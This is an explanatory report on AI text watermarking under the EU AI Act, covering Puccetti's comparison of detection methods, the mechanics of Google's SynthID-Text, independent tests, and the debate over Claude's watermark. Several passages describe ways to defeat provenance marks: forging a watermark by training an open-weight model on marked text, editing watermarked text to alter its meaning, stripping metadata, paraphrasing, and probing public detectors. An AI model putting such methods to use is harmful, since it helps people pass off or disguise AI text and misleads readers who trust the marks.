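Puccetti judged each approach by five criteria: effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. The first three each cover two properties. Effectiveness, for example, depends on how accurately a technique identifies AI text and how well it handles short passages. Each property has a five-step scale described in words, which the table converts to numbers, where 5 is best.

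| Criterion and property | Watermark | Structural mark | Metadata | Logging | Style-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: accuracy | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Effectiveness: short texts | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Robustness: strength of the evidence | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Robustness: survives editing | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Reliability: works across subjects and styles | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
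| Reliability: hard to imitate | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Accessibility | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interoperability | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The scores cannot be meaningfully added, because a 3 for accuracy and a 3 for surviving editing mean different things. They are Puccetti's own judgements, based mainly on published research rather than tests of the companies' products. For example, style-based detectors get a 3 for accuracy, meaning "high performance", although Puccetti also cites research in which they did much worse in real use than on prepared test data.

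Metadata scores best or joint best in every row except surviving editing, where it gets the lowest possible score because a signature is valid only for the exact version the provider signed. A watermark never scores below 3. It can survive changes to a moderate share of the words in a passage of around 200 words.

In the table, logging looks at least as good as a watermark for text, and better at surviving edits. But the criteria omit privacy, which is logging's main drawback. A provider would have to store all its users' output, which Puccetti considers incompatible with users' right under EU data protection law to have their data deleted. This may be why the final Code allows logging only as a supplement and requires any provider that uses it to give users control over what the provider stores.

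No approach met all the criteria, and two of the aims conflict. A mark that survives editing also survives malicious changes, so someone could take a watermarked paragraph saying that a medicine is safe, insert "not", and pass off the result as the chatbot's own statement. Signed metadata would reveal the change, but is easy to remove. Using both does not solve the problem, because an attacker can delete the metadata and then edit the watermarked text.

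An attacker might also imitate a watermark without knowing the key. The attacker can train an open-weight model on a large amount of watermarked text so that it produces the same pattern. The provider's detector could then wrongly attribute that model's text to the provider's chatbot.

In a January 2026 study, published between the first two drafts of the Code, Puccetti recommended metadata and watermarks as the main techniques for general-purpose chatbots, with logging and style-based detection as possible additions. The final Code takes much the same approach, and the European Commission confirms that the drafters considered the expert studies it had commissioned. Puccetti also suggested that a trusted authority could run a central service that passes a text to each provider's detector. The Code leaves it to the companies to build something similar.

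The study recommends structural marking for open-weight models because people who run these models themselves may be able to switch off an ordinary watermark. A structural mark is part of the model itself, but it is a weaker signal.

### Is one rule for all AI content a mistake?

The most fundamental legal criticism concerns Article 50(2) more than the Code. In Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), Paul Friedl argues that the Act applies one technical solution to many different problems. A faked video of a politician, a scam message and a flood of low-quality articles harm people in different ways. The remedies involve platforms, researchers and public authorities as well as AI providers, but Article 50(2) places the duty on providers alone. Friedl contrasts this with China, where platforms and users also have duties, and with India, whose rules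 focus on intermediaries.

A good reply to the complaint about uniformity is that providers can't know how their text will be used. A chatbot's 300 words about vaccines could become homework, a private email or a fake news report, so a duty to mark only deceptive text would force the provider to guess. With a uniform mark, whoever comes across the text later can take the context into account. Context also matters at that later stage under the Act, since deployers have to label only deepfakes and certain published texts.

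This reply does not deal with people who set out to deceive, who can remove a mark or choose a model that never adds one. Friedl therefore thinks the Code was wrong to make forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, entirely optional. Large providers know their own models well and could help to build such tools. Bontcheva and colleagues considered the existing tools too immature to meet the Act's standards, and Puccetti's findings support that view for text. Style-based detectors are vulnerable to paraphrasing and depend heavily on the kinds of text in their training data. If providers had to offer them, teachers would have more results to act on, but many would be poor evidence against a student.

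Friedl also objects that the Code makes most detectors public. Wider access to a detector makes it easier for an attacker to keep changing a fake until the detector no longer recognises it. This argument is strongest for images, audio and video. For text, the Code already allows the restricted access that Friedl favours, which may leave ordinary readers with no way to check a suspicious article themselves.

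Friedl proposes a permanent forum, led by a regulator, in which providers, platforms and others would have to take part. It would regularly review questions such as who gets access to detectors. The Code provides for a task force, but participation is optional. The Code also only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata on uploaded content. The case for a compulsory forum is strongest on this point, because a provider cannot stop a social network from deleting the metadata attached to an image.

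## Google's SynthID-Text watermark

Signatories of the Code must watermark text but may choose their method. Of the available methods, SynthID-Text, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has the longest record in a widely used product. According to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), Google began adding it to text from the Gemini app and website in May 2024, more than two years before the marking duty applied. Dathathri, See and colleagues' *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) set out the full method in the journal Nature that October. On the same day, Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) announced a free version that developers can add to their own models. Anthropic says Claude's watermark is a version of the same method.

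Google also watermarks text outside the Gemini app. According to a reply in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the watermark is in text that other companies' software requests from Gemini and in text from Google's developer tools AI Studio and Antigravity. The person replying to the question, which came from the maker of a small European game, initially said that text requested by other companies' software had no watermark, but corrected this in August 2026 after checking with colleagues. The correction matters to those companies because the European Commission lets them rely on their model supplier's mark.

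### Green lists and keyed randomness

The two families of text watermark differ in what they do to the model's probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) introduced the green-list watermark. Before the model writes each token, a program uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the strictest version, the model may write only green tokens. This is very easy to detect, because a person who doesn't know the lists has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of writing 16 green tokens in a row. But it damages the text wherever only one word fits. If "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the model cannot write the name.

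Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore prefer a softer version. A language model gives each token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The softer watermark adds a fixed amount, δ, to the raw score of every green token. This multiplies the token's probability by e^δ, before the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If "overcast" and "windy" are green in the earlier weather example, their combined probability rises from 37.5% to about 82%. A word that had almost all the probability keeps most of it even when it is red, so the model usually still picks "Obama".

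The detector counts the green tokens. If the lists are equally long and a passage has T tokens, G of them green, it calculates

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T ÷ 2),

which measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4. For 200 tokens this means at least 129 green ones, and the false positive rate is about 3 in 100,000.

A green list distorts how often the model uses certain words, even on average over many different lists. If one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, then with δ = 2 the rarer word would appear about 2.3% of the time on average. Researchers call such watermarks distortion-based. Their effect on quality is modest but measurable, usually as higher perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model.

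Distortion-free watermarks keep the model's original probabilities and use the key only to generate the random numbers that pick each word. A word with a 1% probability still appears 1% of the time, on average over many keys. These watermarks go back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, known as the Gumbel-max method.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) classifies SynthID-Text as distortion-free, at least in its usual setting. Google DeepMind describes the watermark as adjusting the probabilities of tokens, while Anthropic says that only the source of the randomness changes. Both descriptions are accurate, though they can seem to conflict. With a given key and a given run of preceding words, some words do become more likely, but these changes cancel out over all possible keys.

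Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that both families need control over the program that generates the text.

### How a tournament chooses the next word

SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament. Google's name for the scores that come from the key is g-values, and in the standard version each is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. For every new token, the program goes through these steps:

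1. It combines the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a seed.
2. From the seed, it calculates a g-value for every token in the vocabulary, with a fresh set for each round of the tournament.
3. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities. A tournament with three rounds needs 2³ = 8 candidates, and a likely token will usually be among them several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher g-value for that round wins, and a random draw settles ties.
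5. The winners form new pairs and compete on the next set of g-values, until a single token remains. The model writes that token.

The table below shows one tournament for the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". The eight candidates match the probabilities in the earlier table, with "grey" appearing four times, "overcast" twice, and "windy" and "damp" once each.

| Round | g-values | Pairs | Winners |
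|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey 0, overcast 1, windy 1, damp 0 | grey–overcast, grey–grey, damp–windy, grey–overcast | overcast, grey, windy, overcast |
| 2 | grey 1, overcast 0, windy 1 | overcast–grey, windy–overcast | grey, windy |
| 3 | grey 1, windy 0 | grey–windy | grey |

"Grey" wins with g-values of 0, 1 and 1. It got through the first round despite its 0 because two copies of it were paired with each other. The most likely word often survives this way, so the tournament's results still reflect the model's probabilities.

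Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates for every token, so a program can calculate the effect of each round on the probabilities instead. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, give the formula, which also appears in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026):

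new probability = old probability × (1 + g − r).

Here g is the token's g-value in that round, and r is the total probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1. In the first round above, r is 25% + 12.5% = 37.5%, so the probability of "overcast" rises from 25% to 40.6% and the probability of "grey" falls from 50% to 31.3%. The program applies the formula once for each round and then draws the token from the final probabilities.

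The changes cancel out because, as Feng and colleagues point out, g and r both average one half over all possible keys, so the factor (1 + g − r) in the formula averages exactly 1.

The watermark barely slows a model down. When Dathathri and colleagues timed Gemma 7B, one of Google's smaller models, the 30-round tournament increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. They also adapted the watermark to a common technique for speeding up large models, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. A company using this technique has to choose between the full speedup and the watermark's full strength.

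### Detection by the average g-value

The detector recalculates each token's g-values, which it can do without the language model. The simplest score is the average over all tokens and rounds. With T tokens, m rounds and g(t, l) for the g-value of token t in round l, this is

score = (1 ÷ mT) × the sum of all g(t, l).

Text without the watermark should score about 0.5, and watermarked text should score higher.

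A passage of 200 tokens with 30 rounds has 6,000 g-values, so an average even slightly above 0.5 can indicate a watermark. If the values are independent, only about 1% of unwatermarked passages of this length will score above 0.515. For 400 tokens, the threshold falls to about 0.511.

Repeated phrases make the values less independent. If a student's essay on American politics uses "Barack Obama" thirty times, and the key happens to favor "Obama" in that position, a simple detector would count the same coincidence thirty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues noticed that this can cause false positives with green lists, and they recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

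More elaborate detectors do better than the plain average. A detector can give less weight to later rounds, which carry less evidence than earlier ones. It can also be trained on examples, as it was for most of Dathathri and colleagues' experiments. Hugging Face advises developers to collect at least 10,000 watermarked and unwatermarked texts for training, and to train a new detector for each watermark configuration. The detector can also return no verdict when the evidence is unclear, which lowers the error rate among the texts it does classify.

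### One round with two words

How much evidence a single token provides depends on how much choice the model had. Take a single round in which the model considers only two words, each with a probability of 50%. The program draws two candidates, with two equally likely outcomes:

- **Both candidates are the same word.** Nothing is left to decide, and the winner's g-value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it averages 0.5.
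- **The candidates are different words.** The winner has a g-value of 1 unless both words have a 0, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is therefore 0.75.

The expected g-value of the chosen word is halfway between these, at 0.625. Without the watermark, it would be 0.5.

Now suppose that one word has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. The two candidates will be the same word about 98% of the time, so the key will almost never affect the choice, and the expected g-value is only about 0.505.

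The same reasoning works for any number of words. If their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of drawing the same word twice is C = p₁² + p₂² + …, and the expected g-value after one round is

½ + ¼ × (1 − C).

| Choice | Chance that both candidates are the same (C) | Expected g-value |
|---|---|---|
| Four weather words | 34.4% | 0.664 |
| Two words, 50% each | 50% | 0.625 |
| Two words, 99% and 1% | 98.0% | 0.505 |

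A detector needs much more text at 0.505 than at 0.625. With a one-round watermark and a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate, a typical passage would reach the threshold after about 90 tokens if every token were a choice between two equally likely words. If every choice were between a word with a 99% chance and one with a 1% chance, it would take about 55,000 tokens, the length of a short novel.

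More rounds provide more evidence per token, but each round leaves less choice for the next. With two equally likely words, the expected g-value falls from 0.625 in the first round to about 0.609 in the second, because the first round has often already made one word more likely than the other. Dathathri and colleagues therefore find that each added round helps less than the one before.

Computer code carries little watermark signal because much of it is predictable. Once a programmer or a model has written the start of a standard loop, the rest is nearly fixed, and a different symbol would often break the program. Kirchenbauer and colleagues observe that people and models complete such a line in much the same way, so no method could reliably tell from that line alone whether a person or a model wrote it.

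Fixed facts have the same effect. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". The names, dates and quotations in an essay therefore add almost nothing to its watermark.

### Settings that protect quality

The cancelling-out described above happens only when each match has exactly two competitors. With three, a word with an 80% probability and only one alternative would win a one-round tournament just 77.6% of the time on average. Dathathri and colleagues call settings with more than two competitors distortionary. These settings make the watermark easier to detect but somewhat reduce the text's quality. Google chose the two-competitor version for Gemini.

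Even with two competitors, the watermark could push the model into repeating itself. If the same four tokens occur twice in a response, the key produces the same g-values and favors the same next token. SynthID-Text avoids this by applying the watermark only the first time a run of four tokens appears in a response. When the run appears again, the model chooses the next token normally.

The protection applies to each response separately. If thirty students give Gemini the same essay question, the same key will favor the same words in similar places, so their answers may resemble one another slightly more than they would without the watermark. Google could reduce this similarity by also storing the runs of tokens from earlier responses, but that would make the watermark harder to detect.

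### Google's test on 20 million Gemini responses

Before adopting the watermark, Google tested whether users would notice it. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Users could rate any response thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

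The test was large and used random assignment. People used Gemini for their own purposes and had no reason to look for a watermark, so the result is good evidence that the watermark did not make the chatbot noticeably worse overall.

Google's test is weaker evidence about particular uses. Google reported only overall figures, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, and nobody outside the company could check them. A loss of quality in a small category, such as programming help in one language, might not show in the average. The ratings also come only from users who chose to click, and a user may give a thumbs-up to an answer with an error they haven't noticed. Nemecek and colleagues add that Google tested only the version designed to preserve quality, which was unlikely to show a large difference.

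Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller study and published the data. Human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions from a collection of requests for simple explanations. The raters showed no significant preference for either on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

Neither study measured how often a detector finds the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues tested this with Gemma and Mistral models and found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the Gumbel-max method in texts of the same length, particularly when entropy was low. The distortionary version of SynthID-Text also had a higher detection rate than the green-list method for the same loss of quality.

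### An independent test of the public method

In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published measurements of quality and detection. They used the free version of SynthID-Text, with two competitors per match, on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The test therefore covers the public method, not Gemini, Claude or any other company's product.

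For prose, they gave each model 500 open-ended prompts and collected three answers to each. The first had a watermark. The second had no watermark but used the same sampling seed, the number that starts the model's ordinary random choices. The third had no watermark and used a different seed. A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, so comparing the two unwatermarked answers shows how much ordinary answers differ, and how large a difference must be before the watermark is a likely cause.

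For code, they used ten attempts at each of 364 programming problems and ran each program against a set of tests. They had decided in advance what would count as no meaningful change: at most 5% in perplexity, a win rate between 45% and 55% when another language model compared the answers, and at most five percentage points in the share of correct programs.

| Measurement | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
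|---|---|---|
| Prose: perplexity change with watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Prose: perplexity change with new seed only | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Prose: win rate of watermarked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Code: correct with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code: correct without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Prose: detection rate at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Prose: detection rate at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
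| Prose: separation score | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Code: separation score | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detection rates assume a false positive rate of 1%. The separation score is the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The watermark did not measurably affect the quality of prose. On Llama, changing the seed altered perplexity more than adding the watermark did. A watermarked answer was also about as similar in meaning to an unwatermarked one as two unwatermarked answers were to each other.

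In the code tests, Gemma wrote correct programs about as often with the watermark as without it, but Llama's success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The seed control showed no comparable drop, so the watermark probably did some harm there. The margin of error extends slightly beyond five points, so Nemecek and colleagues could not confirm that the loss was within their limit. The loss may have occurred because the changes in probability cancel out only over many keys, while a company or a researcher uses one key at a time. Even so, the result gives little support to the claim that watermarks inevitably ruin code. Nemecek and colleagues contrast it with earlier research in which a green-list watermark on every token clearly reduced the share of working programs.

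The method was weaker at detection. The detector missed about three in five watermarked passages at 200 tokens, the minimum length at which the Code requires a watermark, and more than two in five at 400 tokens.

On code, the detector did barely better than chance. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart. Most of the programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

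Nemecek and colleagues see this as a problem for providers, who are legally required to make their output detectable. The problem is smaller than they suggest for source code, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude it from the marking duty. Their concern applies more to other predictable text, such as factual summaries, which providers must mark.

SynthID-Text's detection rates are much lower than some reported for other watermarks. OpenAI reports about 80% at 200 tokens for its own watermark on psychology texts, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98.4% of 200-token passages with a green list, at a far lower false positive rate. These figures come from different models, texts and detectors, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a strong green-list bias and had an early model, OPT-1.3B, continue news articles. Later chatbots tend to have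 less entropy. Dathathri and colleagues explain that larger, more advanced models are often more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can increase that certainty. Better models may therefore be harder to watermark.

However, Nemecek and colleagues scored texts by the plain average of the g-values, and a trained detector would probably have found more of the watermarks. They also tested only English prompts and had a language model, rather than people, judge the prose. Google and Anthropic may use other settings and better detectors, but outsiders currently cannot test these, as Nemecek and colleagues argue.

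### Rewriting, translation and other languages

Google DeepMind says its watermark can survive cropping, changes to a few words and mild paraphrasing, but that the detector's confidence can fall greatly after a thorough rewrite or a translation. Nemecek and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from published research on the wider family of methods. A watermark may also survive more rewriting in a long text than in a short one, because more of the pattern may remain.

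The evidence on languages other than English is less settled. Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text works consistently across languages, and regard this as an advantage over style-based detectors, which do poorly in languages missing from their training data. Nemecek and colleagues cite later evaluations of text watermarks in 11 languages, in which quality and detectability varied by language. According to their review, no company has published detection rates by language for its own chatbot. A university in Budapest therefore can't assume that figures from English prompts hold for essays in Hungarian.

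## Anthropic's watermark in Claude and the public reaction

Google had watermarked Gemini's text for more than two years, but the practice caused little public argument until August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would do the same with Claude. Anthropic announced this by updating a help article, which PPC Land notes is in the privacy and legal section of Anthropic's website. The company did not explain how the watermark worked until four days later, after the first complaints.

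Every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 watermarks its text from the first day. Anthropic builds the watermark into the model, so it appears in the Claude app, the programming tool Claude Code and other companies' products that run on Claude, including those that access it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The watermark applies worldwide, and Anthropic offers no setting to turn it off.

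### Why the watermark is worldwide

Raschka wondered why Anthropic did not limit the watermark to users in the EU, since a company can add it while the model writes, without retraining the model. Someone replied that the AI Act covers Anthropic because it offers Claude on the EU market. That explains why Anthropic has to watermark text, but not why it does so for users outside the EU.

Anthropic says it applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region", and that it will keep looking at other approaches. It doesn't say why this is difficult, but one likely problem is that an American company can build a chatbot on Claude and offer it to Europeans, and Anthropic may not know where the reader is. The problem should be smaller in Anthropic's own app, and OpenAI later chose to watermark ChatGPT's text only in the EU. In early December, Anthropic's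 help article still described the watermark as worldwide.

Anthropic cites only the EU's rules, but California's may also have influenced it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that new transparency rules took effect in California in the same week.

In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, published on Daring Fireball, the technology blogger John Gruber blames Anthropic, rather than the EU, for imposing the rule on people outside the EU. He adds that no other provider had said it would mark all its text outside the EU. But Gemini's watermark predates the EU requirement.

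### Older models after 2 December

Anthropic used the transition period to add the watermark to older models in stages. *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an email telling developers that watermarking would start on 3 November for Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An essay generated by Sonnet 4.6 in October therefore has no watermark. By early December, Anthropic listed text watermarks for all 19 models in its table, going back to Opus 3.

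The watermark may still be unreliable in six of the older models (Opus 3, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6) if a developer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k setting. Temperature controls how readily the model departs from its most likely token, and the other two limit how many tokens it considers. At a temperature of zero, for example, a model always writes the most likely token, which leaves no random choice for the key to influence.

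In its email, Anthropic mentioned this problem only for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Cornelißen reports that the company advised developers who rely on the watermark for their own legal compliance not to change the settings. The help article did not mention the problem then, but now lists all six models. Most students use a chat app and will never see these settings, but anyone who can write a short program for Claude can change them.

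### Involvement, not authorship

If a detector finds Claude's watermark, Claude probably chose some of the words. The result does not show who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes the same distinction in its title. Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a law firm's note to other lawyers, gives the example of one lawyer who has Claude draft a whole legal brief and another who writes the brief and asks Claude only to correct the grammar or translate it. Both briefs may carry the same type of mark. Somebody may also have changed the text after Claude produced it, or combined it with other material.

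The more of the words Claude chooses, the stronger the pattern is. When Claude proofreads an essay, it writes out the whole text again, but it copies most of the words and so makes almost no choice about them. The table below applies the simplified scheme from the beginning to an essay of 1,000 tokens. It assumes that 60% of the tokens Claude freely chooses score a 1, compared with 50% of the tokens it copies.

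| What Claude did | Tokens it chose | Expected number of 1s | How often chance gives at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the grammar | 50 | 505 | About 2 times in 5 |
| Rewrote half the essay | 500 | 550 | About 9 times in 10,000 |
| Translated the essay | 1,000 | 600 | Less than once in a billion |
| Wrote the essay | 1,000 | 600 | Less than once in a billion |

If the detector were set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked essays, it would flag only about 2% of the proofread ones. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that a handful of corrections may be too few to detect.

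A student who writes an essay in Hungarian and has Claude translate it into English gets the same result in the table as a student who has Claude write the whole essay. Claude has less freedom when it translates, because the meaning is fixed, so the pattern in a translation may be somewhat weaker. But a detector's score could not reliably distinguish the two students.

According to Anthropic, light edits by a person will probably leave some of the watermark, while a rewrite that replaces every word removes it. Raschka notes that someone without the key can't see which words carry the pattern. To be confident of removing the watermark, they would have to change many words, which could make the text worse.

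### The mismatch with the law's editing exception

The AI Act does not require a mark on text if an AI system has only made standard edits or has not substantially changed the meaning. Claude's watermark instead depends only on how many words Claude was free to choose.

| Task | Claude's watermark | Does the law require a mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Faint, often undetectable | No |
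| Rewriting in a different style | Stronger the more Claude changes | Yes, if the change is material |
| Translating | Throughout the text | No |
| Summarising | Throughout the text | Yes |
| Writing source code | Sparse, mainly in comments | No |
| Writing a new essay | Throughout the text | Yes |

Press coverage focused on the first row. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude to tidy up their press releases could leave an AI watermark in them. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, pointed out that the European Commission's own example of exempt editing is grammar correction. Stan added that Claude marks a proofread email, while a publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a label if a named person takes responsibility for it.

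Claude watermarks some kinds of text that the law exempts. This matters most for translations, which Claude marks throughout, and least for proofread text, where the mark is usually too faint to detect.

The exceptions allow a provider to leave out the watermark but don't require it to, so Anthropic breaks no rule by marking more text than it must. To follow the exceptions exactly, Anthropic would need a separate system to judge every request because, as Stan explains, a watermark in the model can't distinguish a full draft from a corrected comma. A student could then try to get an unmarked essay by calling the request "proofreading".

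James Padolsey, a programmer whom Gruber quotes, accepts that the blanket approach may be convenient but objects that it "discards distinctions the law expressly attempted to preserve". This criticism seems right for translations. However, a mark on exempt text does not oblige the user to disclose anything. Barnes & Thornburg stress that the law does not generally require people to disclose every use of AI.

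### Gruber's objection: adulterated writing

Gruber's main complaint is about language. He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so "leaped at the chance" and "jumped at the opportunity" are different sentences. He wants a model to choose the most precise word every time, within the limits of speed and cost, and finds it "patently offensive" that anything except the user's needs should influence the choice. He also objects to watermarking private conversations, where Claude chooses words to suit a detector that nobody will ever use. Even a harmless choice becomes suspect, because the reader can't know whether the model wrote "bananas" instead of "pineapple" because of the meaning or because of the watermark key.

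Anthropic replies that the random choice was already there. It compares the watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi can later work out where they came from.

This answers one part of the objection well. Gruber argues that a watermark must "by definition" make text worse, because it sometimes favours the model's second choice of word. But an unwatermarked model also writes its second choice quite often. If "grey" has a probability of 50% and "overcast" 25%, ordinary sampling picks "overcast" at random one time in four. Gruber's description of a model favouring a green list of words better fits the other family of watermarks. Claude's method keeps the original probabilities on average over many keys.

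Tests are needed to show whether readers would notice any difference in practice. Google's thumbs-up data is a crude measure of style, though Gruber goes too far in calling it worthless here on the grounds that nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down for choosing the wrong fruit. A study for the European Commission (2026) concluded that marking methods do not significantly lower text quality, and independent researchers found no measurable loss in prose from the public version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic reports that its internal tests showed no effect on Claude's content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures. A blind comparison by professional editors, with Claude's watermark switched on and off, would be better evidence, but only Anthropic could arrange it.

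Tests can't settle the rest of Gruber's objection, because someone who believes that a writing tool should serve only its user will object to the watermark even if no reader can detect it.

### Mistakes in code and facts

Some users worried more about errors, particularly in programs, than about style. Anthropic replies that the watermark has no effect where only one answer will work, as in much code. The watermark can appear where a programmer could choose freely, as in the wording of a comment, without affecting how the program runs. Gruber took this to mean that Anthropic values precision in code but not in prose. But the watermark acts wherever the model has a choice, in code or prose, and prose offers more choices.

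Anthropic's reassurance holds only to the extent that the model assigns a high probability to the right answer. If Claude gives the correct date of a battle a probability of 70% and a wrong date 30%, the watermark key can shift the choice toward the wrong date.

*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, a paper from October 2026, describes how a watermark can add factual errors. Where the text states a fact, the correct token is more probable than its strongest alternative by some margin. The watermark can reduce that margin directly, by favouring the alternative, or indirectly, by changing earlier words and so changing the model's probabilities for later tokens. The resulting sentence can be false but fluent, so a reader who judges only the style would miss the error.

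Ordinary sampling would also choose the wrong date in three cases out of ten, so a watermark is a problem only if it makes errors more frequent overall. With a method like Claude's, the effects should cancel out over many keys, but a single key could make the same wrong date more likely whenever the same few words come before it. Researchers can determine whether errors increase by comparing many answers with and without the watermark. In the independent test of SynthID-Text on code, one model showed no loss and another showed a small one. Nobody has published such a comparison for Claude.

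TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* included a prediction that Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers". Figures on cancelled subscriptions could test this. Many cancellations would show that users disliked the watermark, but not that it had made Claude worse.

### Masnick's objection: stigma for legitimate use

In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), technology writer Mike Masnick agrees that people should be upset, but for different reasons than Gruber's. He has no sympathy for people who fear they can no longer cheat, and he is not very worried about word choice, since anyone who lets an AI write is already letting it choose the words.

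Masnick worries that watermarks will lead to false accusations. Masnick uses AI to review and edit articles but not to write them, and would like others to recognise such differences. One rating scheme has five levels of AI use, but a watermark shows only whether AI was used. Masnick fears that the many people who are hostile to any use of AI will use a detector to attack those who work with it responsibly. Masnick also thinks the law addresses the wrong danger, because deepfakes have caused less trouble than legislators expected.

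*LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026), an article for IBM, argues that Claude's watermark is not the "scarlet letter" some people fear, because its strength may even indicate how much Claude contributed to a text. *On AI Text Watermarking* (Erz, 2026) likewise argues that many critics misunderstand either the effect of watermarks or the purpose of the law. Anthropic itself warns that a detected watermark is not conclusive. It also restricts access to its detector, so readers cannot simply test a stranger's article.

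These replies help the person who asked Claude to fix some commas, but they do little for the student with the translated essay, whose watermark may be as strong as the one in a cheating student's essay. A detector's result also may not be good enough to support a formal accusation. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested public versions of three methods, including SynthID-Text, and concluded that watermark evidence is not ready for forensic use.

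Schools and employers could test part of Masnick's prediction by recording how many people they accuse because of a watermark, and how many of those people had used AI within the rules. Which uses deserve blame is a social question that such records can't settle. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a university commentary in Monash Lens, welcomes the new openness but says it is risky until people share an understanding of what the mark means.

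Gruber and Padolsey add that watermarking burdens the wrong people, because a dishonest user can run the text through a paraphrasing tool that adds no watermark. Padolsey's own website, Declaude, rewrites AI-sounding text in plainer prose and would weaken a watermark as a side effect. Anthropic concedes that a full rewrite removes the watermark, but doubts that the result would still count as AI-generated. That answer is weak if another AI did the rewriting. Gruber also repeats a claim that providers must forbid users to remove watermarks, which would make rephrasing a breach of contract, but the final Code requires such a ban only for metadata.

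### Can Anthropic trace a text to a customer?

Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor the key contains anything that could reveal a user, an organisation or a chat. InfoQ (2026) similarly reports that the watermark does not encode the customer's identity or the prompt.

Some users were not reassured, because a watermark can identify a customer without containing a name. If a provider gave each customer a separate key, it could trace a text to a customer by testing the text with each key until one matched.

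An outsider who has only a text cannot tell whether the provider does this. Without the key, the words look like the result of ordinary random choices, whichever key the provider used. The detector's output doesn't reveal this either, because it can report "Claude's watermark found" after trying one shared key or a million separate ones.

Separate keys are technically possible. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) mentions research in which patterns that depend on the key persist across many outputs and can support monitoring. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) ties the key to a single session to prevent forgery, though it marks AI agents' decisions, not their prose. When the key did not depend on the session, an attacker who had studied 200 marked records could forge up to 41 out of 50 new ones well enough to pass the detector. With a fresh key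 for each session, only one forgery passed. Preventing forgery could therefore be a legitimate reason for a company to vary its keys.

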